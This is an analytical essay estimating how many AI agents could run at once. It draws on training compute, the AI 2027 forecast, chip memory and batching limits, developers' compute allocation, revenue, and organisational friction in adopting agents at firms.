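| Stays at GPT-4's level, close to Aschenbrenner's assumption | 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token | 2.3 billion |
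| Equals the brain's, at Carlsmith's figure | 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second | 23 million |
| From chips, with 100 times GPT-4's parameters | 10<sup>14</sup> operations per token | 25 million |

The first three rows use the same computers and the same definition of a worker but differ by a factor of more than 200,000. Nothing else in the calculation changes the count as much. Replacing 10 tokens a second with Aschenbrenner's 100 a minute would multiply the count by six. If the model needed 1,000 times as many tokens as a person for the same work, the count in every row based on tokens would fall by a factor of 1,000.

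The three rows in the middle of the range agree by coincidence. The brain figure is unrelated to the size of language models, and Karnofsky's lower figure would have given 230 million.

The two extremes are easier to judge by the amount of training text each implies. The computing power needed to run a model rises in proportion to the computing power used to train it only if the amount of training text stays the same. The estimate of 10,000 workers in the first row therefore assumes a 2030 model trained on only 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was. Developers are unlikely to build such a model, since Llama 3 was already trained on 50 times as many tokens.

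The third row has the opposite problem. Using 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations to train a model of GPT-4's size in the ordinary way would take about 67 quadrillion tokens, over 2,000 times the 30 trillion that Aschenbrenner gives for a public collection of web pages with the duplicates removed. But his case for stable costs doesn't require models to stay that size. He argued that better algorithms would make models cheaper to run about as fast as their growing size made them more expensive. By 2024 developers paid less to use GPT-4 than they had paid for GPT-3 at its release, and GPT-5 later needed fewer operations per token than Davidson's figure for GPT-4. The assumption of stable costs has therefore fit the past few years better than the square-root rule. It is much less certain that costs can stay stable through another ten-thousandfold increase in training, and I would give the billions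 in the third row little weight without a reason to think they will.

### AI 2027's million copies

The AI 2027 forecast of about a million copies by the end of 2027, each at 50 times human speed, also starts from a developer's computing power. But it allocates only 6 per cent of that power to running the copies, and it measures capacity mainly by memory, because a chip must load the model's parameters and a record of what the copy has read and written so far to produce each token.

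The forecast is based on a hypothetical chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory, which a leading company might design for itself. A compressed model with 10 trillion parameters would fill 5 terabytes. After some overhead, the remaining 11 terabytes would hold the records of 440 agents, at 20,000 tokens each. A thousand of these chips could run 440,000 copies, at about 45 tokens a second.

The company could also spread each stored model over ten chips and give it only ten agents to serve. The same thousand chips would then run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but there would be 440 times fewer, so total output would fall by a factor of about 15. Davidson had assumed no loss of output, so that 10 million copies at human speed could become a million at ten times that speed. Aschenbrenner used a rule from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which one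 copy that is 25 times as fast replaces 125 ordinary ones, so total output falls by a factor of five.

AI 2027 forecasts that by the last quarter of 2027 the company will have 10,000 of its new chips for automated research and a model that needs only 2 trillion parameters. The summary gives a million copies running at 500 words a second. The detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, which is about 32 times human speed by the forecast's own conversion. The total thinking would equal that of 50 million people by the summary's figures and 19 million by the table's. The table may show an average for the quarter while the summary shows the level at its end, but the forecast does not explain the gap.

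So far, its assumptions about existing hardware look fairly accurate. It projected that the leading company would use 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, around 9 per cent of the world's 18 million, and Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI was 1.74 million. It also projected that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25 times a year, while Epoch AI has reported growth of 2.6 times.

The assumption for 2027 is harder to meet. In the forecast, the leading company has 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year. To reach that, OpenAI's fleet would have to roughly triple in 2026 and again in 2027. If it grew 2.6 times a year, it would reach about 12 million, so for the forecast to hold, the leading company would also have to take a growing share of the world's chips.

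A shortfall of that size would reduce the count by perhaps a third, but the assumed reduction in model size has a larger effect. AI 2027 predicts that automated research will produce a superintelligent system with a fifth as many parameters as the company's best model had at the start of the year. Without that improvement, the same chips would produce roughly a fifth as many tokens. The count therefore depends on much of the rapid progress that it is used to explain.

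### When a model needs longer to think

The early estimates use a fixed number of tokens for each worker. Since then, developers have built reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, and agents that read and write for hours on one task. Aschenbrenner expected models to use more tokens but thought his figure of 100 tokens a minute already allowed for this.

These estimates allowed too few tokens for each worker. On software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour of a person's work, or about 1,700 to 17,000 a minute. At those rates, Aschenbrenner's estimate of 100 million workers falls to between 600,000 and 6 million. Lower prices make up some of the difference, since GPT-5's tokens cost about a third as much as GPT-4 Turbo's. Davidson's estimate of 300,000 would fall to between 11,000 and 110,000.

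Longer thinking also affects when the first expert-level system arrives. A developer can often get a better result from an existing model by letting it write more, try several approaches or work with other copies, instead of training a larger one. A model that cannot match an expert at an ordinary pace might therefore do so with far more computation. Davidson notes that many weaker systems thinking for a long time might produce expert-level work, but his definition of expert-level AI excludes them.

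Suppose a model of GPT-4's size could do an expert's job, but only with 1,000 times as many tokens as Davidson assumed. The computers that trained it could run 300 such workers. A later model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data might do the same job with the number of tokens Davidson assumed, and its training computers could run 3 million workers. The correct forecast for when AI will first do the job would be the date of the earlier model, but for a few years after that date the world would have hundreds of these workers per developer, not millions.

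devrandom makes the same point about the risk of a sudden change: if groups of weaker models reach expert level first, at a higher cost for each instance, fewer will be able to run when that happens. The gap might not last long. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of performance has been falling 13-fold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold disadvantage would disappear in a little under three years.

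A forecast that puts expert-level AI earlier because models can think for longer should also include fewer AI workers at the start, so it is a mistake to combine the early date with the large workforce.

### Whether the training chips become free

A developer that has just trained the best model has a strong reason to start training the next one, and it also needs chips for experiments. In the last quarter of 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario, the leading company uses 20 per cent of its computing power for training runs, 22 per cent to generate training data, 35 per cent for experiments and 13 per cent to serve customers. It uses 6 per cent to run automated researchers, because running more of them would leave too little computing power for the experiments they design.

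Under that plan, the automated researchers have less than a third as much computing power as the training runs. If the company used all its chips to run copies, the copies would have five times as much computing power as the training runs. A count based on the training computers alone could therefore be too high or too low, depending on how the company uses its chips.

The developer may not own the computers either. A reader of Cold Takes asked what would happen if a company rented its servers and spent nearly all its money on training. Karnofsky replied that the first such model might use up everything its developer had. But if investors had paid for training while the outcome was uncertain, he expected them to provide at least as much again once the model was shown to work. Falling hardware costs would also soon let someone afford both training and running such a model. This seems right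 for a system that can do valuable work, though the developer would have to raise money after training before it could run the workers.

Buying or renting more hardware can also raise the number of AI workers well above what the training computers can run. Karnofsky expected AI workers to earn enough to pay for this hardware, and thought their number could quickly reach billions. A company whose model could do any remote job could outbid most other users of rented chips, because it could use each chip to do paid work.

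Several companies with similar models would bid against one another for chips. In his newsletter, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes AI demand driving up the price of computers, and links to an essay by Patel on why computing power might become more than ten times as expensive. If the price rose tenfold, a company with a fixed budget could rent only a tenth as many chips. The total number of AI workers would not necessarily fall, because a rival that outbid the company would probably run its own model on those chips. Competition therefore affects a forecast of one company's AI workforce much more than a forecast of the world's.

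Security could be a tighter limit. A government that feared theft of the model might allow it to run only on government-controlled computers, however many others were for rent. In that case, the training cluster would again be a reasonable starting point for estimating the number of AI workers.

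## Estimates from chips: how many agents the hardware can serve

Analysts can now estimate the number of AI chips from sales instead of inferring it from training runs, and benchmarks measure how many agents one machine can run. Combining the two gives an upper limit on how many agents the hardware can run at once. That limit depends heavily on the size of the model and on how much text each agent has to keep in context, because of how a machine divides its time among agents.

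### How one machine serves many agents

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the input. All the input tokens are already available, so the model can process them together, and its speed depends mostly on how fast the chips calculate. It stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to read the whole input again for each token it writes.

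In the second stage, decoding, the machine produces the output one token at a time. For each token, the chips fetch the model's parameters and the agent's cache from memory. Each token takes little arithmetic, so the chips spend most of this stage waiting for data. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver each second, therefore limits how fast they can produce tokens.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, May 2026) gives figures for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with 1 trillion parameters. Compressed, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so reading the parameters once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. If only one agent used the rack, it could get at most about 1,150 tokens a second.

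If 100 agents share the rack, it can fetch the parameters once for all of them, because each agent's next token needs the same parameters. This is called batching. The rack must also fetch each agent's own cache, which takes about 0.28 gigabytes for an input of 8,000 tokens, so 100 agents add 28 gigabytes to a 500-gigabyte fetch. Each agent runs about 5 per cent slower than it would alone, but the rack produces about 95 times as many tokens.

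Batching stops increasing total output once the calculations take as long as the fetching. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, Emberson and Sevilla calculate that this happens at about 870 agents per rack. Beyond that, every new agent slows the others.

Longer contexts lower that number. An agent's context is all the text it has to take into account, including its own earlier work. The cache grows in proportion to the context, so at 128,000 tokens each agent's cache would take about 4.2 gigabytes. At that length, the caches of about 120 agents would take as much memory as the model itself, compared with about 1,800 agents at 8,000 tokens. The amount of computation grows even faster than the cache, because the model relates each token to every token before it. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, batching stops helping at about 130 agents instead of 870.

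Operators can recover some of this capacity. While decoding waits for memory, the idle arithmetic units can start reading the next batch of requests. A small draft model can also predict several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in one pass. Drafting roughly triples decoding speed but doesn't speed up reading, so total output rises by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

For agents, the largest saving comes from keeping the cache between steps. A coding agent may make hundreds of requests in a session, and each one repeats nearly everything that came before. In *AgentX*, a hardware benchmark based on real agent sessions, more than 95 per cent of the input was already in a cache (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). The machine then has to read only the new part, such as the latest test result. But the cache takes up memory even while the agent waits for a program to finish. A count in H100-equivalents,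 which cover only arithmetic, can therefore be badly wrong for long-running agents.

### What the newest chips could produce

Emberson and Sevilla applied their calculation to all of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300 chips. At the end of 2025 there were about 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, together roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. To account for chips running below their rated speeds in practice, they fitted their model to 111 test runs of an earlier version of Kimi. In the best fit, chips reached 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory bandwidth. This cut the estimated output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

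On that basis, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second if every request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if every request had 128,000. With the same hardware and model, the longer input reduces output by a factor of 40.

Emberson and Sevilla assumed that each user needs at least 35 tokens a second. They did not convert their result into a number of agents, but dividing it by 35 gives between 14 million and 570 million simultaneous sessions. Each session would generate text about four times as fast as Epoch AI assumes a person thinks.

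Neither end of that range is a good estimate for agents. The upper end suits a chatbot that answers short questions, whereas coding agents typically have inputs of around 25,000 tokens and often far more. The lower end assumes the machine reads 128,000 tokens from scratch for every 1,000 it writes, but caching avoids most of that reading. The hardware could therefore serve well over 14 million long-context agents if it has enough memory for their caches.

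The upper end also relies on a large extrapolation. Before the adjustment for losses, the model overestimated output in the test runs by a factor of five on average. The error was smaller on systems with high output, but even the largest Kimi tests used systems much smaller than a full rack of 72 chips.

Benchmarks that run agents directly avoid some of these problems. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that Nvidia's GB300 system sustained 57.5 agents per chip on coding work. If every GB200 and GB300 could sustain that many, the 3.4 million chips would support about 195 million agents. That is within the range calculated from Emberson and Sevilla's figures, but the GB200 is weaker than the GB300, and the tests used a different model.

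### How many agents by the end of 2027

Li and Bye used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory to estimate how many agents future hardware could run. AI chips need this fast memory, which is stacked and packaged next to the processor, and its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips the shipments projected for 2025 to 2027 could supply, then multiplied by the number of agents that one such chip could run.

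The number of agents the hardware can serve depends heavily on the model. In the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, Stewart estimates that it could run 30 to 60 million agents using Claude Fable 5, the lowest figure for the five models in the estimate. The range for frontier models, the most capable ones, goes up to about 170 million. The same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents using the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro.

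If they ran day and night, the DeepSeek agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees, about one for every person alive. The frontier agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million employees. Li and Bye compare these figures with an estimated 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

The number of agents per chip explains most of the spread. If Li and Bye used a rate for DeepSeek close to the 57.5 agents per chip in Nvidia's result, their 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300-equivalents. Each of those chips could run only one or two Fable 5 agents. A larger model leaves less memory for caches and needs more arithmetic for each token. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so any estimate for Fable 5 has to allow for a wide range.

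The ceiling depends on which models can do the work. It is billions of agents for jobs that DeepSeek V4 Pro can do, but only tens of millions for jobs that require Fable 5. The range of jobs that cheaper models can do is growing quickly, however. In June 2026 *The Epoch Brief* reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Before the end of 2027, when the projected hardware would all have shipped, cheaper models may therefore be able to do much of what only the most expensive ones can do today.

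### How fast capacity is growing

Published growth rates for AI hardware range from 2.5 to 4.6 times a year. They differ mostly because the analysts measured different things over different periods.

Emberson and Sevilla found that the world's computing power for AI was growing by a factor of 3.4 a year and its memory bandwidth by a factor of 4.1. Serving a model takes both, so in the long run the slower-growing one limits capacity. They concluded that the capacity to serve a model of fixed size, at a fixed context length, grows by a factor of about 3.4 a year.

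The higher figure, from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, covers only agent work in the most recent year. Since 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold over the same year, each unit of it could handle, on average, nearly 1.8 times as much agent work. Li's measure, set out in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), also counts memory and the links between chips, where newer systems have improved most.

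In Nvidia's benchmark, a GB300 ran 41 times as many agents per chip as an H200, from the generation before Blackwell, which sustained only 1.4. The GB300's rated 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times as high. One likely reason for the larger gain is that H200s usually work in servers of eight, where a very large model takes up much of the memory and leaves little for caches. The 72 chips in a GB300 rack can share one copy of the model, which leaves most of their memory for agents' caches.

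A gain like that comes from replacing one kind of system with another. Once most of the world's chips are in large racks, agent capacity should grow at closer to the rate of the chips themselves, unless the next generation brings a similar jump. Treating growth of 4.6 times a year as a trend would therefore be risky. Over two years, that rate multiplies capacity by about 21, compared with about 12 for growth of 3.4 times a year.

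Even growth of 3.4 times a year may be too high an estimate for the next few years. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) found that total capacity had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. But *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity must eventually slow to match. It seems to have nearly done so already, given the 2.6 in Li's comparison. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart also see signs of a further slowdown in sales, but they say these aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations.

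All these rates apply to a fixed model. The number of frontier agents will grow more slowly than capacity if developers use the extra hardware to run larger models, and faster if they get the same performance from smaller ones.

### Chips that are not available

Li and Bye's ceiling assumes that every chip made with the projected memory runs agents. Many of those chips will be used for other work or will sit idle until there is a data center with power to run them.

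Chips take time to install, so fewer are running than have been sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million of these were running by then. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install chips, and later that year that it took weeks, so the shorter delay may be more typical of efficient operators. Delays matter more when sales are growing quickly, because a large share of all chips ever made is then only a few months old.

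Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google and Meta own about a third of the total, but Google rents much of its share to cloud customers, and both companies use a lot of computing power to choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see.

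The leading AI companies' share of the world's computing power is growing. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world total tripled. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together start with 20 per cent of the world's supply and keep growing that much faster than the total would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. Leading companies are already renting computing power from competitors. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

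The leading developers use most of their chips for research and training. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's share for customers was 44 per cent in October 2025. Anthropic has good reason to increase its own share, since customers pay for what they use, but it also has to train the next model to keep them.

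The table applies these deductions to Fable 5, the most demanding model in Li and Bye's estimate. It uses the shares from 2025 and 2026, since nobody knows what they will be at the end of 2027.

| Hardware counted | Share kept at each step | Fable 5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| All chips made with memory shipped in 2025–2027 | All | 30 to 60 million |
| Only those installed and running | 60 to 80 per cent | 18 to 48 million |
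| Only those that leading developers use | Half | 9 to 24 million |
| Only those serving customers | One third | 3 to 8 million |

The last row is about a tenth of the first. If the leading developers' share of the world's chips rose to 80 per cent, the last row would rise to 5 to 13 million. Between 3 and 8 million agents running without a break would work as many hours as roughly 13 to 34 million full-time employees. That would still be a very large workforce for a few companies to sell, but far smaller than the headline figure.

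Which of these deductions to make depends on the question. A forecast of how many frontier agents customers could hire by a given date needs all of them. A forecast of all AI labour should skip at least part of the last deduction, because developers also run agents for research, and Anthropic's figure for research and development would include them. An estimate of what a company could do in an emergency might need only the first two, since the company could stop training for a month and run agents on all its chips. Chips outside the leading laboratories can't run Fable 5, but they can run open models, so they belong in a count of DeepSeek agents.

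### Supply and demand

For most of 2026, the evidence has suggested that customers want more agents than the remaining chips can run. If they wanted fewer, the hardware ceiling would not affect the number running.

Emberson and Sevilla compared supply with several rough measures of demand. Google was processing about 1.2 billion input and output tokens a second across its products. The newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at around 5 billion. Both figures were growing about tenfold a year, nearly three times as fast as the capacity to serve a fixed model.

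They also estimated how many tokens programmers might use. Meta's 85,000 employees had used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey about 47 per cent of developers said they used AI every day. If the same share of engineers used tokens at Meta's rate or Apple's limit, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With contexts of 128,000 tokens, the Blackwell chips could supply 500 million a second.

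The top of that range is hard to take as a forecast because it assumes that about 14 million engineers would each spend Apple's maximum allowance. The bottom is based on actual use at one company, and it is below the chips' capacity even for the longest contexts.

The figures for all providers also leave more spare capacity than the article's title suggests. Counting both input and output, the Blackwell chips could process about 65 billion tokens a second with the longest contexts and 180 billion with the shortest. That is 13 to 36 times the 5 billion that providers were processing. But if only a third of the chips serve customers, and each token costs four times as much to produce as one from Kimi K2.6, capacity falls to between one and three times current use. (Emberson and Sevilla's guesses about profit margins imply a ratio of about four for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model at the time.)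 Demand growing almost three times as fast as supply would use up that spare capacity within about a year.

This calculation could be too high or too low. Many of the tokens came from much smaller models, and the older chips, which have 60 per cent of the world's computing power, could serve some of the demand. But providers need spare capacity for busy hours, and real systems may perform worse than modelled.

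Prices and rationing are better evidence of a shortage, because they don't depend on a model of how chips work. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of using a chip had risen about 30 per cent that year. Anthropic had lowered its subscribers' usage limits at peak times and offered them incentives to work at other hours.

Rationing by the hour also shows why the number of agents running can stay below the ceiling during a shortage. If most agents start work when a person gives them a task, demand rises and falls with the working day, and some chips that are overloaded in the afternoon will be idle at night. Developers can fill some of the quiet hours with training or jobs that aren't urgent. But Li and Bye multiply the number of agents by 4.2 to convert them into full-time employees, which assumes the agents have useful work all night and all weekend.

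Token counts may exaggerate the growth in demand, too. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens were cached, meaning that the model had already read that text. A cached token needs much less computation than a new one, so if tokens rise tenfold largely because agents are rereading their own histories, computation need not rise tenfold. The increase does require more memory, which is also scarce. It also doesn't mean that agents are doing ten times as much work, since an agent that keeps its whole history in view adds to the token count at every step, whether or not the step achieves anything.

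A shortage wouldn't necessarily leave ordinary users without AI. Emberson and Sevilla expect the largest models to become more expensive and everyday use to move to smaller ones, which are improving fast enough to match today's best models soon. In that case, the total number of agents could keep growing rapidly while the number of frontier agents grew only as fast as the hardware. A forecast that depends on expert-level work should use the number of frontier agents.

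### The revenue that full use would bring

A shortage in 2026 could be over by the end of 2027, after two more years of rapidly growing shipments. Li and Bye tested this by calculating how much the projected hardware would earn if it were busy. They found that if only 20 per cent of it served paying customers, at the prices developers charged in October 2026, revenue would be between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year.

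The upper revenue figure is twice the lower one, as with the 30 to 60 million Fable 5 agents, which suggests that the estimate is based on that model. If so, a fifth of the hardware would run 6 to 12 million agents, and each would bring in about $440,000 a year, or $50 an hour around the clock. That hourly rate is similar to the low end of what a software engineer costs. Some customers would gladly pay it for an agent that works several times as fast as a person, but customers are much less likely to have 6 million such jobs that continue through the night.

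Current revenue is far lower. In October 2026 Stewart put Anthropic's at $65 billion a year and OpenAI's at $40 billion, with six leading Chinese developers together earning about a tenth as much as those two. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) gave Anthropic's revenue as $17 billion for the quarter, a rate of $68 billion a year. Its *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) put OpenAI's at about $50 billion a year. Revenue of $2.6 to $5.3 trillion would be 22 to 45 times Anthropic and OpenAI's combined $118 billion or so, although that hardware would also serve the customers of Google and others.

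Li and Bye calculate that if the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. That would be less than half of the lower figure. Anthropic's revenue rose 47 per cent from the second quarter to the third, a pace that would still be nearly fivefold over a year, but OpenAI's had barely changed in two months. OpenAI's flat revenue is evidence that demand is not growing tenfold a year for every developer's models, though a company that is short of chips can also stop growing because it has nothing more to sell.

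The chips could be busy despite the gap. Duane McMullen, a reader of Li and Bye's article, objected that holding prices constant was a big assumption when they had been falling by about half every quarter. Cheaper agents would each bring in less money, so the same chips could be fully occupied and earn far less than $2.6 trillion. A company that has already paid for a chip does better to rent it out cheaply than to switch it off, as long as the price covers electricity and other running costs.

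Low prices would affect later purchases more. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Across the industry, spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year. If revenue reaches only $1 trillion by the end of 2027, developers and their suppliers may struggle to justify another large increase in spending. Chips already installed would probably keep running, but the growth rates above would not continue into 2028.

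## Organisational friction: how fast firms can put AI workers to use

Organisational friction is whatever keeps an able and affordable AI worker idle or under-used inside a human organisation. An AI worker may lack a password for the database it needs, or a hospital's lawyers may not have decided who pays if the AI makes a mistake. A bank may need its regulator's approval to use one. Once these obstacles are cleared, staff still have to learn which jobs to hand over, and somebody has to assign and check the work.

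If an agent is idle because it can't do the job or costs more than the work is worth, the cause is capability or price rather than organisational friction.

Some of these obstacles arise only once. When a firm has connected one agent to its records, later copies can use the same connection. One-off obstacles delay growth in the number of agents running at once. Checking takes time for every piece of work, so it can hold that number down for as long as people have to do it.

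### How many agents are running

No government publishes a count of AI agents. Chopra (2025) points out in *The Invisible Economy* that the Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks human employment but has no framework for measuring agents. The best figures come from AI companies and cover their own staff.

In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If each needed as much hardware as a Claude Fable 5 agent, they would have occupied 15,000 to 30,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 1 to 2 per cent of the roughly 1.5 million in the world at the end of 2025.

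The number is so far below the ceiling partly because of friction, and partly because training, experiments and customers also use chips that could otherwise run internal agents.

Anthropic also estimates that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This share can't be converted into a number of agents, because one agent might lead a project on which hundreds of agents work, while many others do small parts of projects that people lead.

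OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in mid-August. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By November the ratio was 5.7, or about 46 agent-hours for each person's working day, equivalent to nearly two agents running around the clock. At that ratio, a research organisation of 3,000 people would have an average of about 5,700 agents running at any moment on a working day.

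A small group of heavy users accounts for much of this. In August the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of agent work a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the highest figure at $23,000 a day by November.

Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures growth by the same kind of spending. The ratio of agent workdays to human workdays grew much more slowly, taking about three months to rise from 3.1 to 5.7. The two measures may cover different periods, but spending can also rise without more agents running, because staff can choose a more expensive model or a faster setting.

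In an extreme case described in daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*, Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer, ran 100 coding agents at once for 30 days. The bill came to about $430 per agent per day, but would have been about $100 without the fast setting. At those prices, a researcher who uses $7,000 of tokens a day might be running 16 agents with the fast setting or 70 without it.

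### The same tool in different organisations

Comparing organisations that use the same tool gives a better idea of how much friction matters. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares how OpenAI's staff, people with business accounts and people with personal accounts used Codex in June 2026. Codex is OpenAI's agent for coding and office work.

| | OpenAI staff | Business accounts | Personal accounts |
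|---|---|---|---|
| Active ChatGPT or Codex users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Nearly all | 17.3% | Under 1% |
| Codex's share of the text that the two products wrote | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |
| Codex users who used a stored set of instructions that week | 96.2% | 30.4% | 25.7% |

Johnston and colleagues argue that adoption depends on context as well as on what the model can do, because use differs among places where the same model is available. They attribute these differences to factors such as access to files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and arrangements for reviewing the results.

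OpenAI's staff also differ from other users in ways unrelated to friction. They can use the tool as much as they like at little cost to themselves, and many of them write software, which agents do well. A manufacturer's staff might use agents less even if the agents had access to every file.

Legal work allows a fairer comparison, since contracts probably vary less between companies than engineering jobs do. In January 2026 OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20 per cent of their AI-written text, and within another month about 75 per cent. Among legal staff with business accounts at other companies, it produced 1.9 per cent of the average user's text in June. Once OpenAI had run training sessions and collected regular feedback, and the tool had improved, a department could change its habits in weeks.

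However, few OpenAI employees kept agents running all day. On 11 June the median employee's agents ran for a total of two and a half hours. At the 99th percentile they ran for about 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running nonstop. Free access and a willing employer had led almost all staff to use Codex, but most still had to find tasks for it and deal with its output.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a sample of 500,000 stretches of work by the company's coding agent, Claude Code. When the agent stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 per cent of cases. Missing passwords or access accounted for 12 per cent, and seeking approval for 11 per cent. Users interrupted the agent most often to supply missing technical context or correct it.

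Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that the models could work more independently than people let them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users' trust and habits were changing as well as the models. New users had every action approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used the tool 750 times did so in over 40 per cent.

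That is reasonable evidence of friction, but it does not show how large the friction is. Experienced users were still supervising, since they interrupted in about 9 per cent of stretches, against 5 per cent for beginners. And an agent that needs a correction has reached a limit of its own ability, or at least of what it knows about the job.

### What surveys of firms measure

Many surveys measure AI adoption outside the AI industry, and their headline figures range from about a fifth of firms to nine tenths. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, attributes the spread to differences in who was surveyed and what counted as adoption.

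In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9 per cent of the American businesses in its sample paid for an AI product in September 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 per cent of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

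Fewer firms use agents widely. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's survey report (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40 per cent of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent.

Genpact, which sells AI and outsourcing services, got a higher figure by asking whether firms had any agents in production. EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of respondents did, but only 20 per cent used them broadly and consistently across the business, and 9 per cent had finished reorganising the way they operate. Genpact has a commercial interest in the last figure being low, because it can sell its services to firms that have not finished reorganising. Still, the three figures fall in the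 order one would expect if buying agents is easier than reorganising work around them.

None of these surveys counts running agents, and a firm that answers "yes" could have very few. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two thirds of executives used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 office staff. If 17.3 per cent of them each run one agent for two and a half hours a day, an average of 18 agents are running at once over the 24 hours of a working day. If all the staff do so, the average is about 104. If the firm reaches the ratio of running agents to staff that OpenAI's research organisation had in November, the average is 1,900. The firm would count as an adopter in all three cases, but it would have more than 100 times as many agents running in the third case as in the first.

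### The argument that adoption will be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish inventing an AI method from developing useful products, deciding to use those products, and spreading them through an economy. A laboratory may improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it still has to test it on its own patients, decide who is responsible for errors and change its staff's routines.

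Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people, organisations and institutions can change only so fast, and that a more capable model does not remove this limit. Firms and regulators have good reason to move slowly where mistakes could kill or ruin someone. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people spending a growing share of their working time controlling AI systems.

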